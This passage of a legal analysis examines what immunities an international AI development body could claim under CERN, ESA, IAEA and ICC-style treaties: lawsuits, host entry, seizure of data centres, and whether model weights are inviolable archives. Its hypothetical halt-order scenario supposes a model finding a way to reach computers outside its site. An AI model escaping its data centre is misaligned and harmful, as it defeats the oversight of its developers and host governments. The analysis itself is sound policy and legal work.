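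- **A US customer whose service failed** would have a strong case. Moving the computers to the Netherlands might not help the body, because the exception also covers acts abroad that are connected with commercial activity and have a "direct effect" in the United States.
- **Patients abroad** might sue because a hospital in Brazil had used the model and given them the wrong treatment. The body would compare this to the power plant in India. The patients could reply that the IFC had only lent money, whereas the faulty advice came directly from computers in Virginia. I would not expect the 2021 decision to settle this.
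- **Authors whose books the body had copied for training** could cite a case against the Welsh government. As the trade publication IPWatchdog reports, the Second Circuit held that a copyright claim came within the commercial exception. Companies copy books for the same purpose, which would make it hard to call the copying a sovereign act.

The body might have a stronger claim to immunity if it supplied models only to member governments. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Fourth Circuit held that purchases through a government programme closed to private buyers may fall outside the exception. However, that decision broke with established case law and involved a government buying goods, so it would be a weak basis for planning a multi-billion-dollar organization.

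The 1976 Act also has an exception to immunity for some injuries and property damage within the United States that do not arise from commerce. The exception does not cover claims over discretionary decisions, and the body would probably argue that its decision to release a model was discretionary.

The founders could avoid many of these suits by writing full immunity into a treaty that the United States joins, but they might then have trouble finding customers and suppliers. The trial judge in the ESA case observed that outside companies would hesitate to deal with an organization if they could not expect fair play. The 1945 Act lets an organization waive its immunity in a contract, and most of ESA's licences with the software company accepted the jurisdiction of courts in New Jersey. A body with full immunity could likewise waive it in contracts with the customers it wanted and keep it against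 everyone else.

### When Congress changes the law

Even if a treaty gave an AI development body full immunity, Congress could later pass an ordinary law allowing lawsuits against it, and US judges would have to hear them. Treaties and federal statutes have equal rank in US law, and when the two conflict, judges apply the more recent one, as the Supreme Court did in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888). The other founders could still accuse the United States of breaking the treaty, but they would have to seek a remedy through an international tribunal or diplomacy.

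Judges try to avoid finding a conflict between a statute and a treaty. In 1987 Congress banned offices of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in the United States. The next year, a federal judge in New York refused to close the PLO's mission to the United Nations because Congress had not made clear that it wanted to override the UN's headquarters agreement. This approach gives an organization some protection against careless legislation, but none if Congress names the treaty and overrides it.

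The founders cannot remove this risk by drafting a better treaty, since no treaty can take away Congress's power to pass a later law.

### The United Kingdom

The International Organisations Act 1968 allows the British government to give immunities to an organization that the UK and other states belong to. The government does this through an Order in Council, a form of secondary legislation, and the Act lists the immunities an order may contain. Both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft of the order before it is made.

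The UK signed the CERN Protocol on 18 March 2004. In its *Explanatory Memorandum* (2006), the Foreign and Commonwealth Office told Parliament that the Protocol obliged the UK to give CERN legal capacity and immunities. To meet this obligation, the UK government made *The European Organization for Nuclear Research (Privileges and Immunities) Order 2006* (2006), which was to take effect on the day the Protocol became binding on the UK. Scotland required a separate instrument, whose schedule, the UK government's *European Organization for Nuclear Research*, repeats the main immunities.

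The 2006 order follows the Protocol closely on lawsuits. CERN is immune in its official activities, with exceptions for waivers by its Council, road accidents, the enforcement of certain arbitration awards, and counterclaims in cases it starts. There is no exception for commercial activity. If an AI development body had the same terms and its treaty made selling model access one of its functions, it could be immune in London from a customer's claim that could go ahead in New York.

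The UK government's order gives British citizens and permanent residents less protection than the Protocol does. Both texts protect officials from lawsuits over their official acts. The Protocol lets a state deny its own citizens and permanent residents certain privileges, such as duty-free import of furniture, but not this protection. The order excludes British citizens and permanent residents from the whole article on officials, including the protection for official acts. On the face of the two texts, somebody could sue a British engineer in London for official work that the Protocol protects, and the judge would have to follow the order.

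This might rarely matter to CERN, whose main site is outside the UK. But an AI development body with a data centre near London would probably hire many British engineers, so its lawyers should compare the draft order with the treaty line by line before the UK ratifies.

The government can replace an order with a new one, subject to the same approval by Parliament. Parliament can also pass a statute that removes the immunities, even if this breaks the treaty.

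### Switzerland, the Netherlands and China

Switzerland's Host State Act of 2007, which came into force at the start of 2008, authorizes the Federal Council, the country's government, to grant privileges and immunities and to conclude agreements about them with international organizations. It can do so without a new act of parliament for each organization, which would help a body that wanted to start quickly. The Act also covers some quasi-governmental organizations, so it might suit an AI project that included companies as well as states.

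CERN's status in Switzerland predates this Act and comes from its 1955 agreement with the Federal Council. A Swiss judge can apply such an agreement directly, and its text determines how wide the immunity is. Swiss courts generally follow a treaty over a conflicting statute, but since the *Schubert* case of 1973 they have accepted that parliament may override a treaty if it does so deliberately.

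The Netherlands hosts ESA's main technical centre, at Noordwijk, and is one of Forethought's nine proposed founders. It relies on treaties and headquarters agreements instead of a general immunities statute like the American or British ones. Article 94 of its constitution forbids applying a statute that conflicts with a treaty provision binding on everyone. A later Dutch statute therefore could not remove a directly applicable treaty immunity in court as long as the Netherlands remained bound by the treaty.

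Dutch judges have also recognized immunity where no treaty granted it. In 1985 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands refused to hear an employee's case against the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague, although the tribunal had no headquarters agreement with the Netherlands at the time. The court relied on unwritten international law and limited the immunity to disputes closely connected with the tribunal's work. The ruling is reassuring for an organization that has to open before its headquarters agreement is concluded, but unwritten law is much less precise than a written agreement.

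China does not appear to have a general statute on the immunities of international organizations. Its 1986 regulations on diplomatic privileges cover the offices of the United Nations and its specialized agencies, and mostly refer to the treaties China has concluded. Its Foreign State Immunity Law, in force since January 2024, covers lawsuits against foreign states.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai will therefore depend on its founding agreement and any host agreement it negotiates with China. The New Development Bank, which Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa founded, also has its headquarters in Shanghai and has such a host agreement. The Chinese constitution does not settle whether a treaty outranks a statute. The Standing Committee that approved the AI organization's founding agreement can also pass laws, so a clause protecting the organization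 from later laws would need to be in the agreement itself. Even then, a Chinese judge might not be able to enforce it.

| Host | Who grants immunity | How wide it is | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The President, by executive order under the 1945 Act; a treaty or separate statute can grant more | The same as a foreign state's, with no immunity for many commercial claims, unless a treaty or statute gives more | The President, for immunity under the 1945 Act; Congress, for any immunity in US courts |
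| United Kingdom | The government, by an order that both Houses approve | As the order provides; for CERN, all official activities with a few exceptions | The government, by a new order that both Houses approve; Parliament, by statute |
| Switzerland | The Federal Council, usually by agreement with the organization | As the agreement provides | The Federal Council, by ending the agreement under its terms; parliament, by deliberate override |
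| Netherlands | The government, by treaty with parliamentary approval | As the treaty provides, with some unwritten immunity | The government, by leaving or ending the treaty with parliamentary approval |
| China | The state, by treaty or host agreement | As the agreement provides | The state, by ending the agreement under its terms; the effect of a conflicting statute is unclear |

### The European right to a remedy

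In Europe, an organization's immunity can also conflict with human rights law. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people the right to have a court decide their civil claims. The convention binds the UK, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Germany, but not the international organizations on their territory.

The leading case is *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), brought by two British programmers who had worked for years at ESA's operations centre in Darmstadt while formally employed by outside companies. When the arrangement ended, they sued ESA in Germany, arguing that German law on temporary labour had made them ESA employees. The German courts held that ESA was immune. The programmers then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had denied them access to a court.

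The Strasbourg judges accepted that immunity helps organizations work without interference from individual governments. But they did not think states could escape their human rights obligations by handing work to an international organization. They treated whether the two men had reasonable alternative means of protecting their rights as a "material factor". The judges thought the men did, because they could have gone to ESA's independent Appeals Board or tried to claim against the companies that had hired them out. The judges unanimously found no violation.

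The men's alternatives to suing in a German labour court were not obviously good. The Appeals Board dealt with disputes between ESA and its staff, but ESA denied that the men had ever been staff. The judges did not require the alternative to be as favourable as the labour court. Forethought's plan would put many workers in a similar position, because private companies would employ the engineers who built the organization's models.

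Some national courts have refused immunity when an organization's staff had no adequate forum for their claims. In 2005 France's Court of Cassation denied immunity to the African Development Bank in a dismissed employee's case because the bank then had no tribunal to hear him. Belgium's highest court went further in a 2009 case against the Western European Union, a defence organization. The organization had an appeals body for staff, but the Belgian courts found it insufficiently independent and heard the employee's claim themselves.

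Some courts have upheld immunity even when the claimants had no other forum. Relatives of people killed in the 1995 Srebrenica massacre sued the United Nations in the Netherlands over its peacekeepers' failure to prevent the killings, and the Dutch courts upheld the UN's immunity. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights agreed, holding that the lack of an alternative forum does not automatically violate the right to a court. Its decision relied heavily on the Security Council's special responsibility for peace and security, so an AI development body outside the UN would have difficulty claiming the same treatment.

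A 2017 decision of the Dutch Supreme Court is more useful to an international AI development body. Staff unions had sued the European Patent Organisation over restrictions on strikes and collective bargaining. An appeals court had allowed the case because the unions could not use the organization's procedures. The Supreme Court restored the organization's immunity, partly because individual employees could bring complaints to an international tribunal.

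US courts do not apply the Strasbourg test. In 2016 the Second Circuit dismissed a case in which victims of the Haiti cholera epidemic argued that the UN had lost its immunity by failing to offer them a promised settlement procedure. The court held that the immunity did not depend on the UN keeping that promise. An AI development body with data centres in Virginia and Noordwijk could therefore have a stronger reason to build a fair claims system for its Dutch site than for its American one.

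### Arbitration in place of a court

Article 16 of the CERN Protocol already outlines such a system. Every written contract must include an arbitration clause, except employment contracts, where disputes go to an international staff tribunal. If the parties disagree about what a contract means or whether it has been performed, either can demand arbitration, unless they have agreed on another method. Under a similar rule, a chip supplier would know when it signed the contract that it could take a claim for an unpaid invoice to arbitration.

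A person with no contract has a less certain position. Article 16 also requires CERN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for damage it causes, but it does not name a tribunal for these claims or guarantee arbitration. CERN may choose the method, including referral to a national court, as long as it is fair, impartial, timely and binding. Claims against a laboratory might involve an injured visitor or a damaged field. An AI development body could face thousands of claims from people who had never heard of it before its model harmed them, so it would be better to design the procedure before any harm occurs.

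The founders could use the treaty to set up a standing claims tribunal, with judges whom the body could not dismiss and a procedure simple enough to use without a lawyer. This would help claimants and make a European court less likely to set aside the body's immunity.

Another useful safeguard is a duty to waive immunity. Under the CERN Protocol, whoever can waive an individual's immunity must do so if the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not defeat its purpose. The Protocol does not impose this duty for CERN's own immunity, but ESA's convention imposes a similar one for the agency itself, in a passage the Third Circuit quoted. However, ESA's Council decides whether to waive, and the court did not treat the duty itself as a waiver.

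A claimant who wins an arbitration against CERN may still not get paid. CERN has no immunity from a lawsuit to enforce an award made under Article 16, so the claimant can ask a national court to recognize the award. But the separate ban on seizing CERN's property has no exception for arbitration awards, although the Council can waive the ban.

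## Whether a host could enter or seize the data centres

A host government that feared what was happening in a data centre could send in the police the same day, whereas a lawsuit can take years. If an AI development body copied CERN's Protocol, its buildings and equipment would be off limits to the host, but the Protocol's security clause may allow the host to override these protections.

### Entering the buildings

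Under Article 3 of the Protocol, police, tax inspectors and safety officials may not enter without the express consent of the Director-General or an authorized representative, even if they have a court warrant.

The authorities may assume that the Director-General has consented to entry in a "fire or other disaster requiring prompt protective action", but only if they cannot practicably ask. A government could argue that a model copying itself out of the data centre was a disaster. This argument would be weak if the authorities could still contact somebody at the site, and protective action doesn't obviously include searching the building for evidence. But the Protocol does not define "disaster", so the founders of an AI development body should define it.

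CERN's agreement with Switzerland, published by the Conseil fédéral suisse (1955), has no exception for fires. This matters little in practice because CERN has its own fire service, which handles nearly all emergencies and calls in French or Geneva crews when it needs help. According to a document from the French Sénat, the local French fire service had recently come about five times a year. It came four times in 2017, including three times to help with fires.

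The organization must not let its buildings become a refuge for wanted people. If the police had a warrant to arrest an engineer accused of stealing model weights, they still could not enter without the Director-General's permission, but the Director-General would have to either let the police in or make the engineer leave.

The protected area can also be smaller than the site. In a 1973 letter published by the Conseil fédéral suisse, the Swiss government told CERN that it read the ban on entry as covering only enclosed premises and land, and underground installations. The French agreement has the same limit, according to a report to the French Senate (Taittinger, 1972, *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*). A data centre's electrical substation and cooling equipment may stand in the open beside the building, so the founders should fence them in and list them in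 the host agreement.

### Seizing the equipment

CERN's immunity from execution, in Article 5(2) of the Protocol, covers requisition, confiscation, expropriation, sequestration and "any other form of seizure or interference". Requisition is compulsory use by the state, expropriation is a compulsory transfer of ownership, and sequestration is holding property while a dispute continues. The immunity applies to "executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action", so a law nationalizing a data centre would break the treaty, as would a minister's order.

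The exceptions are limited to temporary measures after motor accidents, deductions from an official's salary to pay a debt, and cases in which CERN's Council waives the immunity. Only a waiver could help a government seize the computers. The ICC's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Criminal Court* is stricter, because no waiver of immunity extends to "any measure of execution". Read literally, this rule would stop a member with most of the votes from using a waiver to seize the computers.

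The US statute of 1945 gives weaker protection. It makes an organization's property immune from search and confiscation but does not mention requisition or expropriation. The US government might therefore argue that it could take the machines if it paid for them. The founders would need the fuller wording in a treaty to cover data centres in the United States.

A government could also leave the machines where they were and forbid the organization to use them. Under CERN's wording, the organization would have to argue that such an order was "interference" with its property. The ICC agreement is clearer, because it exempts the court's property from "restrictions, regulations, controls or moratoria of any nature" to the extent the court's functions require. IRENA's *Agreement on Privileges and Immunities for the International Renewable Energy Agency* (2013) uses similar words, but only for holding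 and moving money. An AI development body that wanted protection from a government moratorium on training should copy the ICC's version.

### The security clause

Article 15 of the Protocol could override all of this, because no other article limits a state's right to take "precautionary measures in the interest of its security". A state that considers such measures necessary must approach CERN as quickly as circumstances allow to agree on how to protect CERN's interests, unless this is "not practicable". CERN must co-operate to avoid harming the state's security.

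A lawyer for the organization would read the clause narrowly, as allowing only temporary measures proportionate to the danger, and would emphasize the word "precautionary". A state can prevent harm by guarding a building or stopping a machine while the danger lasts, without owning either. The duty to consult supports this reading, because the organization would have few interests left to protect if the state could take everything. The list of exceptions in Article 5(2) would also have little purpose if any security concern justified expropriation.

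The government's lawyer would reply that the clause overrides "any provision" of the Protocol, including the bans on entry and seizure. The clause has no time limit and no reference to proportionality. The state and the organization must seek agreement on how to protect the organization, but the state can act without reaching one. If the government believed that a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, it could describe the organization's possession of the weights as the danger and removing them as the precaution.

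CERN's host agreements give a host government some legal support. Article 26 of the Swiss agreement preserves the Federal Council's right to take all useful precautions for Switzerland's security. The French clause, as Taittinger summarizes it, covers useful measures, not only precautions. France and Switzerland went further in a treaty with each other about the site, the *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (Conseil fédéral suisse, 1965). It lets their civil and military authorities take whatever measures they judge necessary for national security, and consulting CERN is optional.

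This 1965 convention is weaker evidence than it first appears, because CERN is not a party to it and it requires the authorities to respect CERN's rights under its own agreements with the two countries. But the security clauses are in those agreements, so this requirement does not settle how broad the clauses are.

Treaties that leave the decision entirely to the state usually do so explicitly. IPPT's *Article 4* reproduces a clause from the Patent Law Treaty that lets a state take "any action it deems necessary" for its essential security interests. Lawyers call such clauses self-judging. In Nicaragua's case against the United States in 1986, the International Court of Justice held that it could review the American measures partly because the treaty in that case did not leave their necessity to the state's own judgment. In a later case between Djibouti and France, it added that a state must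 act in good faith even under a self-judging clause.

CERN's Protocol uses the words "considers it necessary" only in the paragraph on consultation, not in the one that preserves the state's right to take precautions for its security, so a tribunal could probably decide for itself whether a measure was such a precaution. Another organization's protocol, published by the UK government, would give the tribunal a clearer test, because it preserves each state's right to take "all precautionary measures necessary" for its security. But under that protocol the right also covers measures to maintain public order, which could include a response to a protest outside a data centre.

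Little practice exists to settle the matter, and no host appears to have used these clauses to force its way into CERN. Gröniger-Voss (2007), in *CERN An Intergovernmental Organization*, stated without qualification that no national authority could enter without the Director-General's approval and that coercive measures against CERN were impossible. Her slides do not mention the security clauses.

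The two hosts have instead used the clauses as a basis for negotiating rules with CERN. CERN's *Tripartite agreement* with France and Switzerland cites both clauses in its preamble. The agreement covers radiation protection and the safety of CERN's facilities, and gives the host authorities a formal framework for monitoring them, according to *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (ASN, 2010), a press release from the French nuclear safety authority. It entered into force in September 2011, ten months after signature, according to the official Swiss text (Conseil fédéral suisse, 2010).

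On the wording alone, a tribunal would probably accept a short halt or a guard at the gate, but reject a permanent takeover. Its ruling on entry by force is harder to predict, and might depend on whether the government had tried anything less drastic and how soon its agents left.

### Organizations without a security clause

ESA's *Convention-Annex I* makes the agency's buildings and premises inviolable "without prejudice to" two later articles, one on co-operation with national authorities and one preserving each state's right to take security precautions. This structure is less favourable to the organization than CERN's, because the provision that bans entry is itself expressly subject to those articles. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory's agreement with France, printed in the Journal officiel (1977), also makes the laboratory's installations inviolable subject to later articles.

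The IAEA follows a different pattern, common among organizations connected to the United Nations. Its 1959 agreement makes its premises inviolable and protects its property from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and other interference. Its headquarters agreement with Austria gives similar protection and requires Austrian officials to get the Director General's consent before entering. Neither agreement appears to have a general security clause, and the ICC's agreement has none.

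| Text | Premises inviolable | Protection against expropriation | General security clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN Protocol | Yes, with presumed consent in a disaster | Yes, unless the Council waives it | Yes |
| CERN's agreement with Switzerland | Yes, for enclosed areas and underground installations | Yes, with no listed exception | Yes |
| ESA Annex I | Yes, subject to two later articles | Yes | Yes |
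| IAEA agreement of 1959 | Yes | Yes, in absolute terms | No |
| IAEA's agreement with Austria | Yes | Yes, in absolute terms | Apparently not |
| ICC agreement | Yes | Yes, in absolute terms | No |

Under the IRENA agreement, an example of this second pattern, a government that thinks the organization is abusing its immunities must first consult it. If consultation fails, the question goes to arbitration, and the government may withhold the immunity in question only after the tribunal has found an abuse. This procedure would be of little use to a host that thought it had only hours to act.

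Such a host could still plead necessity, a defence in general international law for a state that breaks an obligation in an emergency. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, set out the conditions in 2001. Breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril", and must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states owed the obligation. A state that contributed to the emergency cannot use the defence, and a state that uses it successfully may still have to pay compensation.

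These conditions are hard to meet. Hungary pleaded necessity after abandoning its part of a dam project on the Danube, citing environmental risks. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea in 1997 because the dangers were uncertain and not imminent. A government worried about what a half-trained model might do later would have a similar problem.

An AI development body might therefore prefer the ICC's text, but may not find a host willing to accept it. The ICC's premises contain courtrooms, offices and a detention centre, and are unlikely to endanger the Netherlands, but a government hosting the world's most capable AI systems would reasonably want the power to stop them in an emergency. The founders could offer a clause that lists the permitted measures, such as disconnecting the network or pausing a training run, and makes each one lapse after 72 hours unless an emergency arbitrator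 extends it. The clause could also forbid the host from copying or removing anything.

### Leased buildings, rented chips and outside power

CERN has the advantage of land provided for its own use. Gröniger-Voss notes that its host states supply the site free of charge, and Taittinger describes the lease for some of the French land as symbolic. An AI development body that needed to start quickly would probably rent space in existing data centres, possibly in buildings shared with commercial tenants.

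Article 3 of the Protocol protects the premises "of the Organization", and a host could argue that a rented hall is still the landlord's. Switzerland has avoided this argument in other agreements. GCERF's *Headquarters Agreement* (2015), for a fund in Geneva that works against violent extremism, protects any building or part of a building used for the fund's needs, whoever owns it. Under the same wording, an AI development body's rented hall would be inviolable even if the police could search the hall next door. The body would also need a lasting lease, because a landlord's ending it under its ordinary terms would not count as expropriation.

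Rented chips are a more serious weakness. They belong to a cloud company, so they have no more immunity from seizure than a contractor's own servers. State agents could not enter inviolable premises to collect them, but the government could formally requisition them and order the company to recover them or disable them remotely.

The IRENA agreement defines "property, funds and assets" to include any property the agency administers in carrying out its functions. An AI development body whose agreement used the same definition could claim immunity for rented chips while it was running them. The cloud company's creditors and home government might well object, so buying the chips would be safer.

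A government can also stop a data centre without entering it, by ordering suppliers to cut off its electricity, water or telecommunications. The organization can argue that such an order is interference by executive action. It has a weaker case if a private supplier decides on its own to cut off service over an unpaid bill, or if the government does not intervene in a strike.

The IAEA's headquarters agreement requires Austria to use its powers to see that the headquarters receives electricity, water and other public services. During an interruption, Austria must treat the agency's needs as equal in importance to those of essential government bodies. The CERN Protocol has no similar article. This promise was fairly easy for Austria to make because offices use little power. A large AI data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and a host might refuse to keep one running while it rationed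 power to homes.

The founders could ask the host for a more limited promise not to order or encourage any supplier to cut off the organization except in a general shortage, in which case the host would give enough notice for an orderly shutdown. They could also put generators and fuel tanks inside the protected area. Backup power might last only a day or two, but that would give the organization time to protect its work. During a training run (the long computation that produces a model), engineers regularly save the unfinished weights to storage as a checkpoint. If the power fails, they lose the work done since the last checkpoint and can later resume from it.

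### A halt order, hour by hour

Suppose an AI development body owns a data centre in a host state and is three weeks into a training run. The host's security service warns ministers that the model has found a way to reach computers outside the site. The evidence is credible but incomplete.

At 8.30 a.m., the interior minister telephones the director and orders a halt. If the body's agreement uses CERN's wording, the call begins the consultation that Article 15 requires, and the director must co-operate to avoid harm to the host's security. An outright refusal would probably break the treaty. ESA's text also preserves the host's right to take security precautions. Under the IAEA's or the ICC's text, the minister can ask for a halt but has no security clause to support an order. The ICC's exemption from moratoria would also give the director a direct reason to refuse.

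**10 a.m.** The director offers to disconnect the site from the internet for 48 hours but wants to continue training. The minister refuses because she does not trust the disconnection. Under Article 15, they should be trying to agree on how to protect the organization's interests, but the article gives the director no veto over the halt. The host could reasonably claim to have consulted. Under the IRENA procedure for abuses, the host would still be consulting and would have to win an arbitration before withholding any immunity.

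At noon the government orders the electricity company to cut the power, but the generators start and training continues. Under CERN's or ESA's wording, the cut is probably a lawful precaution even on the narrow reading, because it is temporary and leaves the machines intact. Under the IAEA's or the ICC's wording, it is probably unlawful interference unless the host can prove necessity. The director's offer to disconnect the site would count against the host, because it suggests that the host had another way to remove the danger.

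At 3 p.m., police arrive with engineers from the security service and ask to come in and stop the run. The director refuses. On the broad reading of Article 15, they may enter anyway. They also have a fair case on the narrow reading, because the government has tried two milder measures and neither has stopped the training. The case would be weaker if the government could wait for the generators to run out of fuel. ESA's text leads to much the same result. Under the other two texts, entry breaks the treaty, although the organization's guards would be unwise to resist armed police.

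By 6 p.m. the engineers have stopped the run, and the reported danger has probably passed. The security service now wants to take the storage drives to study the model. If the body has CERN's wording, the two readings now lead to clearly different results. Under the narrow reading, the police may guard the drives but may not remove them, whether or not the weights are separately protected as archives. Under the broad reading, the government can still argue for removal because it needs to know whether other copies escaped. The IAEA's and the ICC's texts forbid the removal.

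Two weeks later, the police are still in the building, and a minister proposes that the state should run the data centre permanently. The measures are now hard to call precautionary, and a tribunal would probably find a breach under any of the four texts. But if the host refused to name an arbitrator, the appointments alone could take two months under the CERN Protocol. By then the security service could have copied the weights, and an order to return the drives would not remove the copies.

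## Whether model weights count as inviolable archives

Suppose the security service's engineers clone the storage drives and then put them back. The organization still has its computers and weights, but the government now has the weights too. CERN's ban on seizing property covers copying less clearly than it covers removing the drives, because the organization has lost only the secrecy of its weights. A ban on interfering with archives would cover copying more clearly if a court accepted that a file of model weights is an archive or a document.

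### What the treaties protect

Article 4 of CERN's Protocol, on archives, protects documents "in whatever form held by the Organization or belonging to it". Either holding or owning a document is enough, so the article covers a supplier's confidential design in a CERN filing cabinet as well as a CERN report in a contractor's office. The article has no exceptions of its own, but the security clause overrides it.

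Another article makes official documents held by CERN's officials inviolable, and a state must grant this even to officials who are its own citizens. If a saved copy of a half-trained model counted as an official document, an engineer could cite the treaty when border police asked to search her laptop.

Older treaties have shorter provisions on archives. ESA's annex makes the agency's archives inviolable in a single sentence that does not mention documents, their form or their location. The IAEA's 1959 agreement also covers all documents that the agency owns or holds, wherever they are, but does not mention their form. The ICC's agreement is close to CERN's but adds "materials being sent to or from the Court", which might protect a drive in a courier's bag even if a judge thought the files on it were not documents.

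The older texts don't mention electronic files, but this probably matters little. In 2009 the International Court of Justice held that the Spanish word for commerce in an 1858 treaty included carrying tourists, because governments that use a general term in a long-lasting treaty must expect its meaning to change. A tribunal could read "archives" and "documents" the same way.

### Document, property or neither

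A trained model is stored as a set of files containing large tables of numbers and information about how the tables fit together. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills about two terabytes. No court appears to have decided whether such files are documents.

The organization's lawyer would first cite the words "in whatever form", then rulings on other electronic records. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018), a case about an embassy's archives, Lord Sumption wrote that "retrievable electronic files are also documents". He thought that a document's content did not affect whether it belonged to the archives. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Commission v Republic of Slovenia* (2020) defines the EU's archives as documents of any type, in any medium, that an institution or its staff have produced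 or received in their work and that relate to its activities. Weights would be an AI development body's main product, so they would easily meet the requirement to relate to its activities.

A host's lawyer would reply that both judgments start from the word "document", and that whether weights are documents is the point in dispute. People write documents for somebody to read. Nobody could learn what the organization had discussed or decided by reading two terabytes of numbers, and engineers use the file by loading it into chips and running it. On this view, weights are more like a machine part than a document. The lawyer could add that archives are inviolable so that an organization can work in confidence, and that if every useful file were an archive, a safety inspector could not examine the software in a delivery robot.

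The comparison with a machine part has some force, but it would also exclude compressed databases, which nobody can read without a machine. It would be odd if an organization lost its protection by compressing its files. Weights also contain information in an ordinary sense, since researchers have got models to repeat passages of their training text. A court would probably accept that weights are documents, though a judge worried about public safety might well find the robot example persuasive.

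The classification would affect the organization's rights in several ways:

| How a court classifies the weights | Whether copying them breaks the treaty | Whether the treaty covers a copy on a contractor's server |
|---|---|---|
| Document or archive | Almost certainly | Yes, if the copy belongs to the organization |
| Property only | Arguably, as "interference" | Yes, if the organization owns the copy |
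| Neither | Only if state agents broke another rule, such as the ban on entry | No |

If the weights were only property, the organization would have to argue that copying them is interference because their value depends on nobody else having them. The article on archives, unlike the one on property, does not specify who can waive the protection, so the founders should decide in advance who can. Otherwise the members with the most votes might claim that power.

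In a country where copyright requires a human author, the weights might be neither documents nor property, since no person writes the numbers that a training run produces. Trade secret law would still forbid some kinds of misuse, but it does not clearly make anyone an owner. Forethought's draft treaty would help by requiring member states to accept the organization as the owner of its models, whatever their copyright laws provide.

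The treaty could settle most of this by defining archives to include model weights, checkpoints, training data, source code and encryption keys, regardless of who made them.

In return, host states might want weights excluded from any clause that protects the circulation of information. Article 8 of the CERN Protocol bans restrictions on the circulation of publications "and other information material" that CERN sends or receives in its official activities. If weights counted as information material, an organization with the same clause could cite it against a government that tried to stop the release of a dangerous model. The founders could exclude weights from that clause and still include them in the definition of archives.

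### The search of Slovenia's central bank

On 6 July 2016, Slovenian police searched the country's central bank while investigating the 2013 restructuring of a commercial bank. They suspected the central bank's governor and some of his staff of abusing their powers. The police took every message in the governor's email account, documents dated 2012 to 2014 from his computers, papers from his office, and files relating to him from the bank's server.

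The governor also sat on the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB), whose archives are inviolable under an EU protocol. The Slovenian central bank objected that the police were taking ECB documents, but the officers carried on without involving the ECB.

In November 2016 a court in Ljubljana ruled that the material did not include any ECB archives, and by mid-December investigators had finished copying the electronic files. The European Commission later took Slovenia to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which decided in December 2020 that Slovenia had violated the ECB's archives and then failed to co-operate in putting this right.

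The EU protocol protects archives in one sentence as short as ESA's, but the judges read it broadly. They held that archives are protected even outside the institution's own buildings, because otherwise the article on archives would add nothing to the separate ban on entering those buildings. They took inviolability to mean protection against any unilateral interference by a member state, regardless of whether the seizure had disrupted the ECB's work or the ECB documents were relevant to the investigation.

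Slovenia complained that the ECB had not labelled its documents or kept them separately. The judges replied that the protection does not depend on labels. The Commission could not identify any ECB documents among the seized files, but the judges inferred from the number of files and the governor's duties that there must have been some. If police took every drive from an AI contractor's office, then by similar reasoning the AI development body would not have to show that it had marked the drives containing weights.

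Slovenia also argued that officials could escape prosecution if the police had to ask permission first. The judges thought this unlikely, because the police can ask the institution to waive its protection and, if it refuses, ask the EU's courts to order access. The judges accepted that a request might sometimes warn a suspect, but the police in this case had already asked the central bank for information several times, so surprise did not seem necessary.

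An organization outside the EU would have no such court. If it refused a request under CERN's rules, the host could take the dispute to arbitration, but a prosecutor could not ask a judge for a quick order. Kaiser, writing on archives and national law enforcement, argues that organizations must themselves limit the risk of deadlock when they co-operate with national authorities. Founders could also reduce the risk by appointing a standing arbitrator who could authorize a search within days.

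A tribunal outside the EU might also decline to follow the judgment. The judges said that "archives" has its own meaning in EU law, which need not match its meaning in other treaties. The remedy was also slow, since Slovenian police had finished examining the documents by June 2018, two and a half years before the ruling. A government that copied an AI model could use it, and perhaps train a better one from it, long before a court ruled.

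### Leaked papers in the English courts

English judges have also considered what happens to a document's protection after it leaves the archives. The International Tin Council was a treaty organization in London that tried to stabilize the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, and the companies that had traded with it sued over their losses. Some wanted to use the council's papers as evidence. The council's archives had the same protection as an embassy's, and it claimed that outsiders had stolen some of the papers, copied them illicitly, or bribed or deceived its staff to get them.

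In *Shearson Lehman Brothers Inc v Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd*, which the House of Lords decided in December 1987, Lord Bridge rejected one side's argument that inviolability restrains only the state. Under that argument, a thief could use a stolen paper in court because no official had seized it. Lord Bridge reasoned that archives are inviolable to keep communications private, and that a court that accepted the paper would condone the violation.

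However, a paper lost its protection if somebody with real or apparent authority had handed it over, and the outcome of the dispute depended on whether this had happened. Lawyers usually read the decision as also meaning that a paper no longer belonged to the council once the council had sent it to a member government, because the council was a separate legal person from its members.

Thirty years later, the UK Supreme Court considered a leaked American cable. Britain had removed the inhabitants of the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, in the early 1970s and created a marine reserve there in 2010. Louis Olivier Bancoult, who led a group of the islanders, argued that the reserve's real purpose was to stop them from returning. His main evidence was the cable, a US embassy report of a meeting with British officials, which WikiLeaks had passed to newspapers. The trial court refused to treat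 it as genuine because the embassy's archives were inviolable.

The Supreme Court unanimously held that the trial court should have admitted the cable, although five of the seven judges thought that admitting it could not have changed the result. They agreed with Lord Bridge that courts generally cannot use documents from an embassy's archives without its government's consent. But nobody had shown that this copy came from the embassy. It might well have come from the State Department in Washington, whose files have no such protection in Britain. In any case, newspapers had already published it.

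Under Lord Sumption's test, a document belongs to an embassy's archives if the embassy's staff control access to it. Staff can keep control of a document they have sent elsewhere in government if they send it on suitable terms. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, Lady Hale added that control includes restrictions on passing a document to others, such as a confidentiality marking.

The judges left some room for a state security exception. In the 1940s a Canadian court convicted a man of giving secrets to the Soviet Union, based partly on papers that a defector had taken from the Soviet embassy. Lord Mance called the decision controversial but did not rule out a similar result in extraordinary circumstances. A government that had received leaked weights might rely on such an exception if it could show that the model threatened its security.

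### Stolen weights, licensed copies and contractors' servers

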